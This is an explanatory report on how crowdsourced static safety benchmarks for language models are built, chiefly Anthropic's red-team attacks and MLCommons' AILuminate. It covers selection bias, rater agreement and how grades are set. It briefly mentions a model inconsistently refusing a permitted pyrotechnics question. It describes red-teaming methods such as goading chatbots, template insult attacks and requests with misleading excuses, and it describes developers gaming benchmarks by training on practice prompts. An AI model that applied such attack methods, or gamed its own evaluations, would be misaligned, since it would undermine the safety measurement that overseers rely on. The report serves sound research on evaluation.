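# Crowdsourced Static Safety Benchmarks for Language Models: How They Are Built and How Long They Stay Informative

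## What these benchmarks are and what makes one informative

A crowdsourced static safety benchmark is a list of prompts, written by many people, for measuring how often a language model gives unsafe answers. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers send every prompt to the model, decide which answers are unsafe and report the share. "Static" means that the prompts do not change after release, so a model from 2026 gets the same prompts as one from 2023. A well-known example is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its first version holds 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 categories of hazard, according to MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026).

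A fixed list of prompts makes models easy to compare, because if two models are tested under the same rules, a difference in their scores should reflect a difference between the models. But developers keep retraining their models while the list stays the same, so a list that once separated safer models from less safe ones may eventually stop doing so. How soon that happens, and how anyone would notice, depends on how the benchmark works.

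### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one. Further training turns it into an aligned model, which has learned to be helpful and to decline harmful requests.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early form of this training at Anthropic. People held conversations with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and picked the one they judged more harmful, without being given a definition of "harmful". Their choices were used to train a second model, called a preference model, which gives lower scores to more harmful replies. Reinforcement learning (adjusting a model by trial and reward) then made the first model more likely to give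 high-scoring replies. The preference model also had to reward helpfulness, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless.

Later recipes add written policies. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI first has a model imitate example answers that follow a policy and then applies reinforcement learning. The older version of this training sorted each request into "comply" or "refuse", which proved brittle. OpenAI's o3 gave a full answer to one version of a technical question about pyrotechnics and flatly refused another version that asked for the same information. For GPT-5 the company changed the reward to

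$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ is the safety of the answer and $h$ its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. An answer with $s = 0$ earns nothing however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low $h$, so it earns little, and the model does best by giving whatever safe help it can.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes training models to refuse as still the most common approach to safety, with a growing line of research on explained refusals and safer alternatives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, lists filtering of the pretraining text, supervised tuning on a policy and reinforcement learning, and reports high refusal rates on harmful prompts as one of the results. Counting refusals and counting unsafe answers are different measurements. They gave nearly the same information when models either complied or refused, but they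 differ once a model can respond helpfully to a risky question without giving away anything dangerous.

### Red teaming

Developers use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, to look for places where this training has failed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy to expose holes in a plan, to cybersecurity. With language models, the red-teamer writes messages to a chosen model, called the target model, and watches for an unsafe reply. Red-teamers may be subject experts or crowdworkers, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also includes automated methods, in which another language model probes the target.

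Many safety benchmarks are fixed lists of prompts found through red-teaming. Unlike a human red-teamer, a fixed list cannot adapt the next prompt to the model's reply. Red-teaming's military origins also affect what people test for. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that picturing a hostile attacker draws attention away from harms to ordinary users.

### Items, judge and score

A safety benchmark has three parts: items, a judge and a score. Each item is a prompt, with any context and success criterion that belong to it. The judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an answer is unsafe, since there is no answer key for this as there can be for a mathematics benchmark. The score summarizes the judge's decisions, usually as an unsafe-output rate, which is the share of items that drew an unsafe answer.

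*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes a benchmark whose items are datasets of prompts, with a written standard that defines a violation. A group of specially trained language models judges responses against the standard, and human raters check a small percentage of the responses. A grading scheme then turns the violations into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

When prompts are written to defeat a model's safety training, the unsafe-output rate is usually called the attack success rate (ASR). In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of safety benchmarks, Solanke (2026) found that some benchmarks count every successful attack, some count each strategy only once, and others grade successes by severity. An ASR of 20% therefore means little without its denominator. Most scores also ignore how bad an unsafe answer is. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*,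 Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates and only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

### Who the crowd is

"Crowdsourced" covers four rather different groups of people.

Paid crowdworkers do small tasks through an online marketplace. The standard example is the red team of Ganguli and colleagues, in which 324 workers in the United States produced 38,961 attacks, though about 50 of them wrote about 80% of the attacks.

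Contest entrants compete in public to make a model break its rules, as in the competitions HackAPrompt and Gandalf.

Contracted writers work for firms that sell data, and they write to a specification. AILuminate got its prompts this way. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* mentions outside suppliers. One of them, Toloka, reports in *Standardizing AI Safety with MLCommons* that it delivered its share in six weeks, with weekly reviews by the client.

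Crowdsourced prompts can come from ordinary users, who chat with a model for their own reasons while researchers collect the conversations. WildChat is a large public collection of such conversations. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ToxicChat as another set drawn from real queries to chatbots. Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic.

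These groups have different goals, so their prompts probably don't measure the same property of a model. A contest entrant keeps any prompt that works against the target model, however odd it looks. A contracted writer writes prompts to fill the categories in the specification, and a user asks for something they want.

Sets that a few researchers wrote or a language model generated are not crowdsourced in this sense, and these two kinds make up much of the field. *SafetyPrompts*, a systematic review of open safety datasets by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, found that 70 of 144 were written by hand, usually by the researchers who published them. Crowdworkers and contest entrants wrote a much smaller share. Another 26 datasets expand human-written templates. Language models generated all of the content in 21 of the 102 datasets released from 2023 onwards.

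Many well-known sets combine prompts from different sources. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list AdvBench as model-generated and HarmBench as the joint work of people and models. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pools seven public sources, including HarmBench and WildChat's user conversations, and holds back 2,000 prompts for testing after removing near-duplicates. *TRACE* (2026) samples 1,993 prompts from WildChat and from S-Eval, an existing set of unsafe prompts. It takes only the WildChat prompts that the dataset's creators had labelled safe, so real users supply only the harmless questions. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 reuse older material, and ten of those consist entirely of it. Two benchmarks with different names may therefore share items, and when they do, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

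### How many there are, and how few get used

The 144 datasets in the SafetyPrompts review appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. Nine date from 2020 or earlier, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024. To see which of them developers used, Röttger and colleagues took the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 model releases, and read what the developers had published with each release. Sixteen of the 29 releases reported some quantitative safety result, and 13 reported a result on at least one open dataset. These 13 used 14 open datasets in total, six of which were used only once. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, was the most common and was used eight times. The crowdworker attacks collected by Ganguli and colleagues were used three times. Eleven of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on undisclosed in-house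 data, which outsiders cannot check.

Newer counts are higher. Yu and colleagues count 210 benchmarks, and Solanke's catalogue, which runs from 2018 into 2026, lists 195. The three projects use different inclusion rules, so comparing their totals doesn't show growth over time. Two of them also disagree about the trend. Röttger and colleagues found more new datasets in 2024 than in 2023, while Solanke found that releases peaked in 2023 and fell 18% the next year. Usage looks uneven in the newer data too, with Solanke placing only seven of the 195 in the "Popular" tier, which is for community standards and heavily cited sets.

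A benchmark's popularity seems to have little to do with how well it measures. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), prompt injection and hallucination. Citations correlated with author prominence and with whether the code ran as supplied, which it did for only 39% of the repositories, but not with code quality. The study did not test whether the prompts distinguish between models, so a benchmark's popularity is no evidence that they do.

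### What makes an item informative

Suppose a benchmark has ten items and a tester runs three models on it, with these results:

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | safe | safe | safe |
| 6 and 7 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 8 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 9 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 10 | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Unsafe-output rate | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Model A ranks ahead of B, and B ahead of C, entirely because of items 8, 9 and 10. On those three items, A gives no unsafe answers, B gives one and C gives three. Each model gives two unsafe answers on the other seven items, so removing those seven would not change the order.

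The arithmetic is general. Let $x_{A,i}$ be 1 if the judge calls model A's answer to item $i$ unsafe, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ items, the difference between two models' rates is

$$R_A - R_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{A,i} - x_{B,i}\right).$$

Any item on which the two models get the same verdict adds zero to the sum. An item that every model passes or every model fails therefore gives no information about which is safer. Making a test harder does not necessarily make it better. For example, replacing items 1 to 5 with prompts that all three models fail would raise every score by 50 points and leave the differences between the models unchanged.

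An item is uninformative only relative to the models being compared. A fourth, less careful model might fail some of items 1 to 5, and those items may well have separated the models of a few years ago. The gap between A and B rests on one answer to one prompt, and a rerun could reverse it, so an informative set needs enough separating items that the differences outweigh chance.

Something like the toy case occurs in practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models received "Very Good" or "Good" on AILuminate under standard use, and that every model tested did worse on adversarial prompts. Models with the same grade may still differ in safety, because AILuminate has only five grades. The drop across all models shows that the adversarial prompts are harder, but doesn't prove that they are any better for ranking the models.

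### Ranking models and estimating risk

So far, this section has treated scores only as a way to rank models. People also read them as estimates of risk. If a model fails 5% of a benchmark, they conclude that about 5% of risky conversations, or even of all conversations, will go wrong. That conclusion requires much stronger assumptions than a ranking does.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the gap by multiplying a model's failure rate in a category by how common such requests are in real use. Their example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from the AIR 2024 benchmark and request frequencies from WildChat. The last column below is recomputed from their inputs because the paper's products for the last two categories do not match those inputs.

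| Category | Test prompts not refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | about 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | about 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | about 900 |

Violence looks like the weakest category on the benchmark, but in use, unrefused requests for sexual content would be about six times as common as those involving violence. These figures still assume that the test prompts resemble real users' requests within each category, and that any answer other than a refusal is unsafe. The second assumption is doubtful for any model trained to give safe partial answers.

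A set can therefore do one job well and fail at the other. Ingenious contest prompts might separate models sharply but reveal almost nothing about ordinary use, because hardly anyone writes such prompts. A random sample of real chats has the opposite problem. At the frequencies above, 10,000 random chats would contain about five on self-harm. A model that mishandled 2.2% of self-harm chats would show no failures in about 90% of such samples, and a model twice as bad would show none in about 80%. The sample would correctly indicate that such failures are rare in use, but it would be close to useless for choosing between the two models.

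The frequency of unsafe answers also does not measure harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could have achieved through an ordinary web search. An unsafe answer that repeats the first page of search results counts as much in the score as one that gives real help to somebody dangerous. Ghosh and colleagues accordingly limit AILuminate's grades to the hazards and uses tested, and add that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

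## How prompts are collected from a crowd and made into a fixed test set

Researchers have asked crowds to break safety systems since at least 2019, when a team at Facebook wanted a better filter for offensive messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and then asked crowdworkers to "beat the system". Workers earned a point for submitting a message that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They had two tries per point, so that they could learn from the classifier's output, and the points had no cash value. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages it had missed and repeated the exercise, collecting 1,000 messages in each of three rounds.

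For comparison, workers who had no classifier to beat also wrote 3,000 offensive messages. About 18% of these contained an obscenity, against 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third, which suggests that what workers write depends on whether they have a classifier to beat and on which classifier it is. In a hand-labelled sample, first-round adversarial messages used more figurative language than the comparison messages (19% against 11%) and more often required knowledge of the world to recognise as offensive (14% against 8%).

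*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) replaced the classifier with a chatbot. Workers tried to goad it into unsafe replies over 14-turn conversations. They labeled each reply by guessing what share of the population would find it unsafe, and at least three other people checked the labels. This produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. For a fixed test, Xu and colleagues took 180 conversations, 30 from each of six chatbots, and cut them short. Each new model supplied the next reply, and people judged whether it was safe.

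Fixing the conversations kept the attackers' skill the same for every model tested. But in any fixed dialogue, the new model has to continue a conversation in which another chatbot wrote "its" earlier remarks and the human was responding to those remarks. The test therefore can't show whether the new model would have steered the conversation elsewhere at the second turn.

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic followed a similar plan on a much larger scale and documented almost every step. MLCommons later built AILuminate quite differently, using contractors and a specification. The projects differed from the start on which harms to test.

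### Choosing the harms

Ganguli and colleagues gave workers a short list of example topics but otherwise let them choose the subject. Afterwards, they asked reviewers to tag a random sample of 1,000 conversations with topics from a list of 20. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were rare. The tag "Other" was also common, so the list did not cover everything workers came up with.

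When instructions are open-ended, the collected prompts include only the attacks that participants think of. The researchers saw no attacks that involved writing code, although the models' training data included Python programs. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they worried that a more prescriptive task would discourage creativity. In their own informal testing, they also found a type of role-play attack that is missing from the released data.

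AILuminate began with a written standard that has 12 hazard categories. Ghosh and colleagues sort these into physical ones such as violent crime, nonphysical ones such as defamation, and two "contextual" ones, sexual content and specialized advice, which an organization can leave out if they are harmless in its product. Each of the benchmark's two sets has 1,000 prompts per category. The prompts represent a "naive" user, who asks outright for the hazardous thing, and a "knowledgeable" user, who knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading excuse. Neither represents an expert who adapts each prompt to the model's last reply, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that such a person would get substantially more unsafe answers.

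The quotas ensure that indiscriminate weapons, which few volunteers might choose to write about, have as many prompts as hate speech. Because each category supplies a twelfth of the prompts, the overall rate also includes a value judgement, counting an erotic chat and instructions for a chemical weapon equally.

The category definitions matter as much as the quotas. For specialized advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, raters look for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy. A correct answer about when and where to vote can therefore count as a violation if it lacks a disclaimer, and bad medical advice can pass if it tells the reader to see a doctor. This keeps labels consistent, but the category measures cautious wording more than the quality of the advice.

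Such choices seem to depend heavily on who makes them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets and found that disciplinary background shaped whether interviewees saw the work as open exploration or as a classification problem. Some wanted to observe jailbreaks "in the wild", and others wanted to fill a technical or regulatory gap. They wrote datasets from scratch, repurposed existing ones, or derived them from people's interactions with models. Twenty-two interviews can't establish how common each approach is.

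Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also argue that practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge such limits in version 1.0 of AILuminate, which tests one prompt and one reply, treats all regions alike and follows US cultural norms. MLCommons says on its benchmark page that it excludes hazards, such as bias, that need a longer context or repeated interactions. A standard that hundreds of people can apply consistently will tend to favour harms that are visible in a single reply.

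### Finding the contributors

Of the 324 workers in the Anthropic study, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. Only 115 answered a demographic survey. None of them was under 25, about 82% were white, and roughly two-thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. Because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether different groups attacked the models differently.

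About 50 people did most of the work, which matters at least as much as the workers' demographics. Some workers were much better than others at attacking the models, so Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed their results with a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline. Their comparisons between models held up. The reanalysis addresses the concern that one model happened to face the best attackers, but it can't add topics and styles that those 50 people did not think of.

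Some of this concentration probably arises from the task itself. Xu and colleagues looked only at each worker's first conversation and found that people who later did more of the task had already been more successful. Success seems to encourage people to continue. This makes collection more efficient, because the good attackers stay, but the dataset increasingly reflects the habits of a few workers.

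According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons considered more than 25 firms, invited six to submit full proposals, and hired three. The three firms supplied roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over hazards and user types. The even split prevents any one firm's style from dominating, but it doesn't limit how much a single writer contributes.

Neither approach necessarily reaches people who know a particular harm well. The three suppliers could produce Hindi prompts with machine translation and human revision, but they had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking Indian culture. MLCommons therefore commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an organization in India, which worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes.

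Adversarial Nibbler, a project on image-generating models by Quaye and colleagues (2024), went further and opened the task to the public. Its organizers sought participants from varied backgrounds, hoping they would find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images and that standard testing would miss. Reusing these varied prompts took extra work. For a pilot set of 774 prompts for image models, MLCommons researchers wrote some themselves and took others from Adversarial Nibbler, but they had to filter the borrowed prompts by hand to fit their categories of sexual and violent content.

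Broader recruitment plausibly finds different failures, but these projects are weak evidence for how large the effect is, because they changed the instructions and working conditions along with the people. Isolating the effect of recruitment would require giving two differently recruited crowds the same task against the same model.

### Instructions and the model under attack

Anthropic asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" through open-ended conversation. It told them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, stick to one topic per attack, and write a short description of their plan before starting. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

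Small changes in the instructions given to workers can alter the data considerably. Partway through their project, Xu and colleagues introduced a new version that told workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing at the bot. They estimated its effect with a logistic regression, in which a coefficient $b$ multiplies the odds of an outcome by $e^b$. The odds that the worker in the conversation called the bot's reply unsafe about doubled ($b = 0.70$), but the odds that independent raters later called the same replies unsafe rose by only about a fifth ($b = 0.19$). The odds that the worker's own message was unsafe fell by about 30%. The new instructions made the attacks politer, but how much more effective they became depends on whether the workers or the independent raters judge the replies.

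Workers also got better at eliciting unsafe replies with practice. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, and by a few per cent with each further task completed. Prompts written late in a project therefore tend to come from more practised attackers.

The choice of target model decides what counts as a successful prompt. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers at random to one of several models without saying which. Showing two replies at every turn doubled the opportunities to catch a bad one. The 38,961 attacks were spread very unevenly over four types of model:

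| Type of target model | Safety measure | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 5,152 | 13% |
| Prompted | Example conversations showing good behaviour | 21,957 | 56% |
| Rejection sampling | Draws 16 replies and shows the two least harmful | 3,981 | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | Trained to be helpful and harmless | 7,871 | 20% |

Only the last row contains aligned models, so about four-fifths of the attacks targeted models that were easier to attack, or at least different. The imbalance was deliberate. Anthropic trained its preference model on workers' choices between replies from the largest prompted model, and that model alone received 17,739 attacks. The data was collected largely as training material and later used as a test.

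In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used the Anthropic attacks as one of the five components of a standard test suite, which they ran on 24 prominent models. Many of the original attacks had succeeded against a model that had seen a few example conversations and had no safety training. They may be too easy to be informative about a model released two years later.

### Pay and what it rewards

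Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between \$7.50 and \$9.50 for each set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, earning \$15 or more, which met or exceeded California's minimum wage then. Upwork freelancers earned at least \$20 an hour. The crowd's work cost at least \$60,000 in total, or about \$1.50 per attack. The researchers estimated that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times as much.

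Paying per set rewarded speed, since a worker earned the same for a lazy attack as for an ingenious one. Some workers found a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and submitted it repeatedly, changing only the group and the first letter.

Paying for success would create the opposite problem, because contest entrants who win prizes for breaking a model have a strong incentive to find one trick that works and submit variations on it. In the Facebook study, the points served only as encouragement, and a limit of five points per round kept any worker from exploiting one weakness indefinitely. MLCommons instead required new prompts in its contracts. Suppliers could write variants of a new "seed" prompt, as long as the variants were not essentially the same prompt.

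Those contracts also required suppliers to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of each prompt, according to Ghosh and colleagues. The process evidently allowed for some machine help, so the description of AILuminate's prompts as human-written may not be fully accurate.

### Contributor welfare

Workers who write attacks have to think up harmful requests and read the replies, and reviewers have to read other people's requests and replies. Anthropic's researchers interviewed professionals who had managed content moderators and adopted much of their advice. In the instructions, the researchers warned workers what they might see, told them to choose topics within their own risk tolerance, and suggested taking breaks and setting a personal schedule.

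Ganguli and colleagues thought reviewing conversations was riskier than writing prompts, because reviewers don't choose the topic. They assigned reviewing only to Upwork freelancers, paid them by the hour so that they didn't have to rush to meet a quota, and set up a chat channel they shared with the research team. Reviewers could preview the harmful text and skip the conversation if they wished.

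In a survey, reviewers gave average ratings of 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling afraid, on a scale from 0 to 4. The highest average was 1.73, for feeling attentive, and several people wrote that they enjoyed the work. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the ratings come from 49 responses by 15 people, answering was optional, and anyone who had quit in distress would be missing. The reviewers also had much closer support than the hundreds of Mechanical Turk workers who wrote most of the attacks.

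These protections also affect what a dataset contains. If workers avoid the subjects that disturb them most, those subjects will be scarce, which may partly explain why child abuse and self-harm were rare in the Anthropic data. A specification with quotas fills those categories, but then someone has to write a thousand prompts about child sexual exploitation.

### Review and cleaning

At the end of each conversation, Anthropic's workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By this measure, about 35% of attacks succeeded, and most ratings were at the two ends of the scale. To find out how much others would agree, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations, half with the large prompted model and half with the large model trained by reinforcement learning.

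They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of raters who agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Among the worker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to two values, counting 3 and 4 as success and anything lower as failure. Without the original worker, it reached 0.55.

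To see what a kappa of 0.49 means, suppose that every rater calls 35% of attacks successful. Two raters who labeled attacks at random at that rate would agree on $0.35^2 + 0.65^2 \approx 55\%$ of them. With this kappa, two raters would agree on about 77% of attacks and disagree on nearly one in four.

Xu and colleagues found similar agreement when raters chose between offensive and safe, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a related statistic) of 0.53. They had screened their raters with a test of at least ten questions and removed anyone who scored below 70%. Since screening didn't bring agreement much higher, carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. People have different ideas of what is offensive, and the Anthropic team had deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

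Quality checks on the prompts can be fairly light. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, or at most 750 prompts across four languages. MLCommons also compared the suppliers' prompts by length and meaning. These checks would catch a supplier whose work was generally poor, but volunteers probably didn't check most of the benchmark's prompts for realism.

Near-duplicates make a set look larger than it is. If a thousand prompts consist of 50 templates with 20 variants each, the variants of a template will tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the results of $m$ variants, the effective number of prompts is

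$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this gives about 95, so a score from these 1,000 prompts would be roughly as uncertain as one from 95 unrelated prompts. Anthropic's public data still contains the template attacks, and Anthropic warns in the documentation that many are redundant. The data also includes an anonymous number for each worker, so later users can at least find the workers who wrote the most and limit their share.

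Personal data is harder to handle. The Anthropic researchers found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract information such as addresses and identity numbers. Some of the information in the replies was invented, and one address they checked did not exist, but they could not verify everything, so they removed every conversation that matched text patterns for phone numbers, addresses and similar details. This was prudent, but it probably also removed many of the successful privacy attacks, because the replies to those attacks are likely to match the patterns. If so, the public set underrepresents a type of failure that the crowd had found.

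### Selecting the prompts

Even after cleaning, most attempts in the pool may be failures. Ganguli and colleagues released the failures along with the successes. Benchmark builders usually want to keep the prompts that worked, since prompts that never work don't distinguish between models. But keeping the successes introduces a bias, because models' answers to the same prompt vary between runs and some successes are luck.

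Suppose a crowd writes 1,000 prompts. Of these, 900 are weak and draw an unsafe answer from the target model 5% of the time. The other 100 are strong and draw one 60% of the time. The builders try every prompt once and keep those that draw an unsafe answer. On average, they keep 45 weak prompts and 60 strong ones, 105 in all. The target gave an unsafe answer to every prompt they kept, so its unsafe-output rate on the new benchmark is 100%.

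Now they run the benchmark again on the same model. The expected number of unsafe answers is

$$45 \times 0.05 + 60 \times 0.60 = 38.25,$$

which is about 36% of 105. The rate has dropped from 100% to 36% although nobody has touched the model. If the developer had retrained it between the two runs, it would have been easy to credit the training with the whole improvement.

The general result is simple. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the pool succeeds, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Prompts enter the benchmark in proportion to $p$, so their average success rate on the next run is

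$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 10.5% and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.027, which again gives 36%. If all prompts were equally strong, the variance would be zero and the selected set would be no harder than the pool. The more the prompts differ in strength, the more selection favors those that work well against this particular target.

This selection distorts rankings. Suppose a second model also fails on 10.5% of the original pool, but its failures are unrelated to the target's. Because the selection doesn't favor prompts that this model fails on, it fails on about 10.5% of the benchmark, while the target fails on 36%. The second model looks more than three times as safe, even though the two are equally safe on the pool. Real models presumably share some weaknesses, which would shrink the gap but might not close it.

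Dinan and colleagues scored their classifiers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is zero if the classifier catches no offensive messages. The original classifier scored 0.0 on all three adversarial rounds because a message entered the data only if that classifier had missed it. From the second round onwards, workers also had to fool the latest retrained version, so that version scored 0.0 too on the round written against it.

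On the third-round test, the classifier retrained once scored 32.1, and its successor, retrained on more data, scored 0.0. Workers in that round were trying to fool the successor and did not need to fool its predecessor, so these scores alone don't show that the extra training made the classifier worse. On the second-round test, the successor scored 64.4 and the predecessor scored 0.0. That comparison favours the successor, both because it had trained on messages from that round and because the workers had targeted its predecessor.

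Builders can reduce the bias by retesting before they keep a prompt. In the example with 1,000 prompts, different rules would have these average effects:

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Prompts kept | Strong prompts among them | Unsafe-output rate on the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10.5% |
| Succeeds on a single try | 105 | 60 | 36% |
| Succeeds at least once in two tries | 172 | 84 | 32% |
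| Succeeds on both of two tries | 38 | 36 | 57% |

Requiring two successes removes nearly all the weak prompts that succeeded by luck, but it also discards 64 of the 100 strong ones. Accepting one success in two tries keeps more of the strong prompts but also lets in more of the weak ones. Anthropic's procedure of showing two replies at every turn is similar. It is a sensible way to find failures quickly, but a lenient test of whether a prompt works.

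Reviewer mistakes lower the rate further. If reviewers also call 5% of the safe answers unsafe, about 45 more prompts enter the benchmark by error, nearly all of them weak, and the rate on the next run is about 28% instead of 36%. Errors of this size are plausible when reviewers agree as little as they did in the Anthropic study.

Retesting filters out prompts that succeeded by luck, but the set is still biased against the model they were written to attack, since a prompt that reliably works on one model may fail on another. To avoid this bias, Xu and colleagues drew their 180 conversations in 2021 from several chatbots. Another remedy is to leave the target models out of the ranking. Sets built from public competitions such as Gray Swan's and LLMail-Inject need the same care, because entrants attack particular systems.

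MLCommons asked its suppliers for prompts that were novel and evenly spread over hazards and user types, but did not require them to succeed against a model. This keeps the selection of prompts from favouring some models over others, but it also means that AILuminate includes many prompts that a careful model will handle easily. At 12,000 prompts, each set is large enough to accommodate a good number of these.

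### Freezing the set and deciding what to publish

Freezing a dataset means no longer correcting it or adding to it. Anthropic froze its dataset of attacks when it published it in August 2022, stating that it would make no updates. The data could help others study attacks and build safety classifiers, and few groups could afford to collect their own. But someone could also use it to train a deliberately harmful model or to find weaknesses in systems already in service. Before the release, Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and representatives of three companies and decided that the benefits were greater, though they regretted that no neutral forum existed for such decisions.

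Full release lets anyone inspect the prompts, find duplicates and rerun the test, but it also lets any developer train on them. MLCommons tried to get some of the benefits of both release and secrecy by drawing two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other confidential for official grading. MLCommons calls all 12,000 practice prompts public, but Ghosh and colleagues specify that only a tenth are openly available and that the rest must be requested.

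Because both sets come from the same pool, a model should do about equally well on them. If its true unsafe-output rate is 2% and the prompts are unrelated, the two scores would differ by more than about 0.35 percentage points by chance only one time in 20. A much better score on the practice set would suggest that the developer had trained on it.

This check can miss training on the practice prompts because the suppliers could write several variants of one seed prompt, and a random draw may put some variants in the practice set and others in the hidden one. A model trained on the practice prompts could then improve on both sets, leaving no gap between its scores. Splitting the pool by seed, so that all variants of a prompt go into the same set, would make the hidden set more independent.

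MLCommons also withholds the exact make-up of its automated judge. A developer who had the judge could use it to filter a model's answers and get a perfect score even if the model were not perfectly safe. Outsiders can see a public sample of 1,200 prompts, but because the rest is secret, they have to trust MLCommons about the quality of the hidden prompts and the judging.

Even with frozen prompts, the grades can move. AILuminate divides a model's unsafe-output rate by that of a reference system:

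$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{ref}}}.$$

To find the reference, MLCommons takes models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, picks the two that score best, and uses the worse of their two scores. It does this for the overall grade and again for each hazard. The grades follow from the ratio, except for the top one:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% unsafe answers |
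| Very Good | $S^* \le 0.5$ |
| Good | $0.5 < S^* < 1.5$ |
| Fair | $1.5 \le S^* < 3$ |
| Poor | $S^* \ge 3$ |

Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers to 4% of the prompts. A model at 3.5% has a ratio of about 0.9 and earns a Good. If better small models appear and the reference falls to 2%, the same answers give the model a ratio of 1.75, and its grade drops to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues intend this because they want expectations to rise as the technology improves. However, grades from different years are comparable only if the reader also knows the reference scores.

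The top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold that allows 12 unsafe answers on 12,000 prompts. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500 would produce about 24 false alarms, enough to keep even a perfectly safe model from earning that grade.

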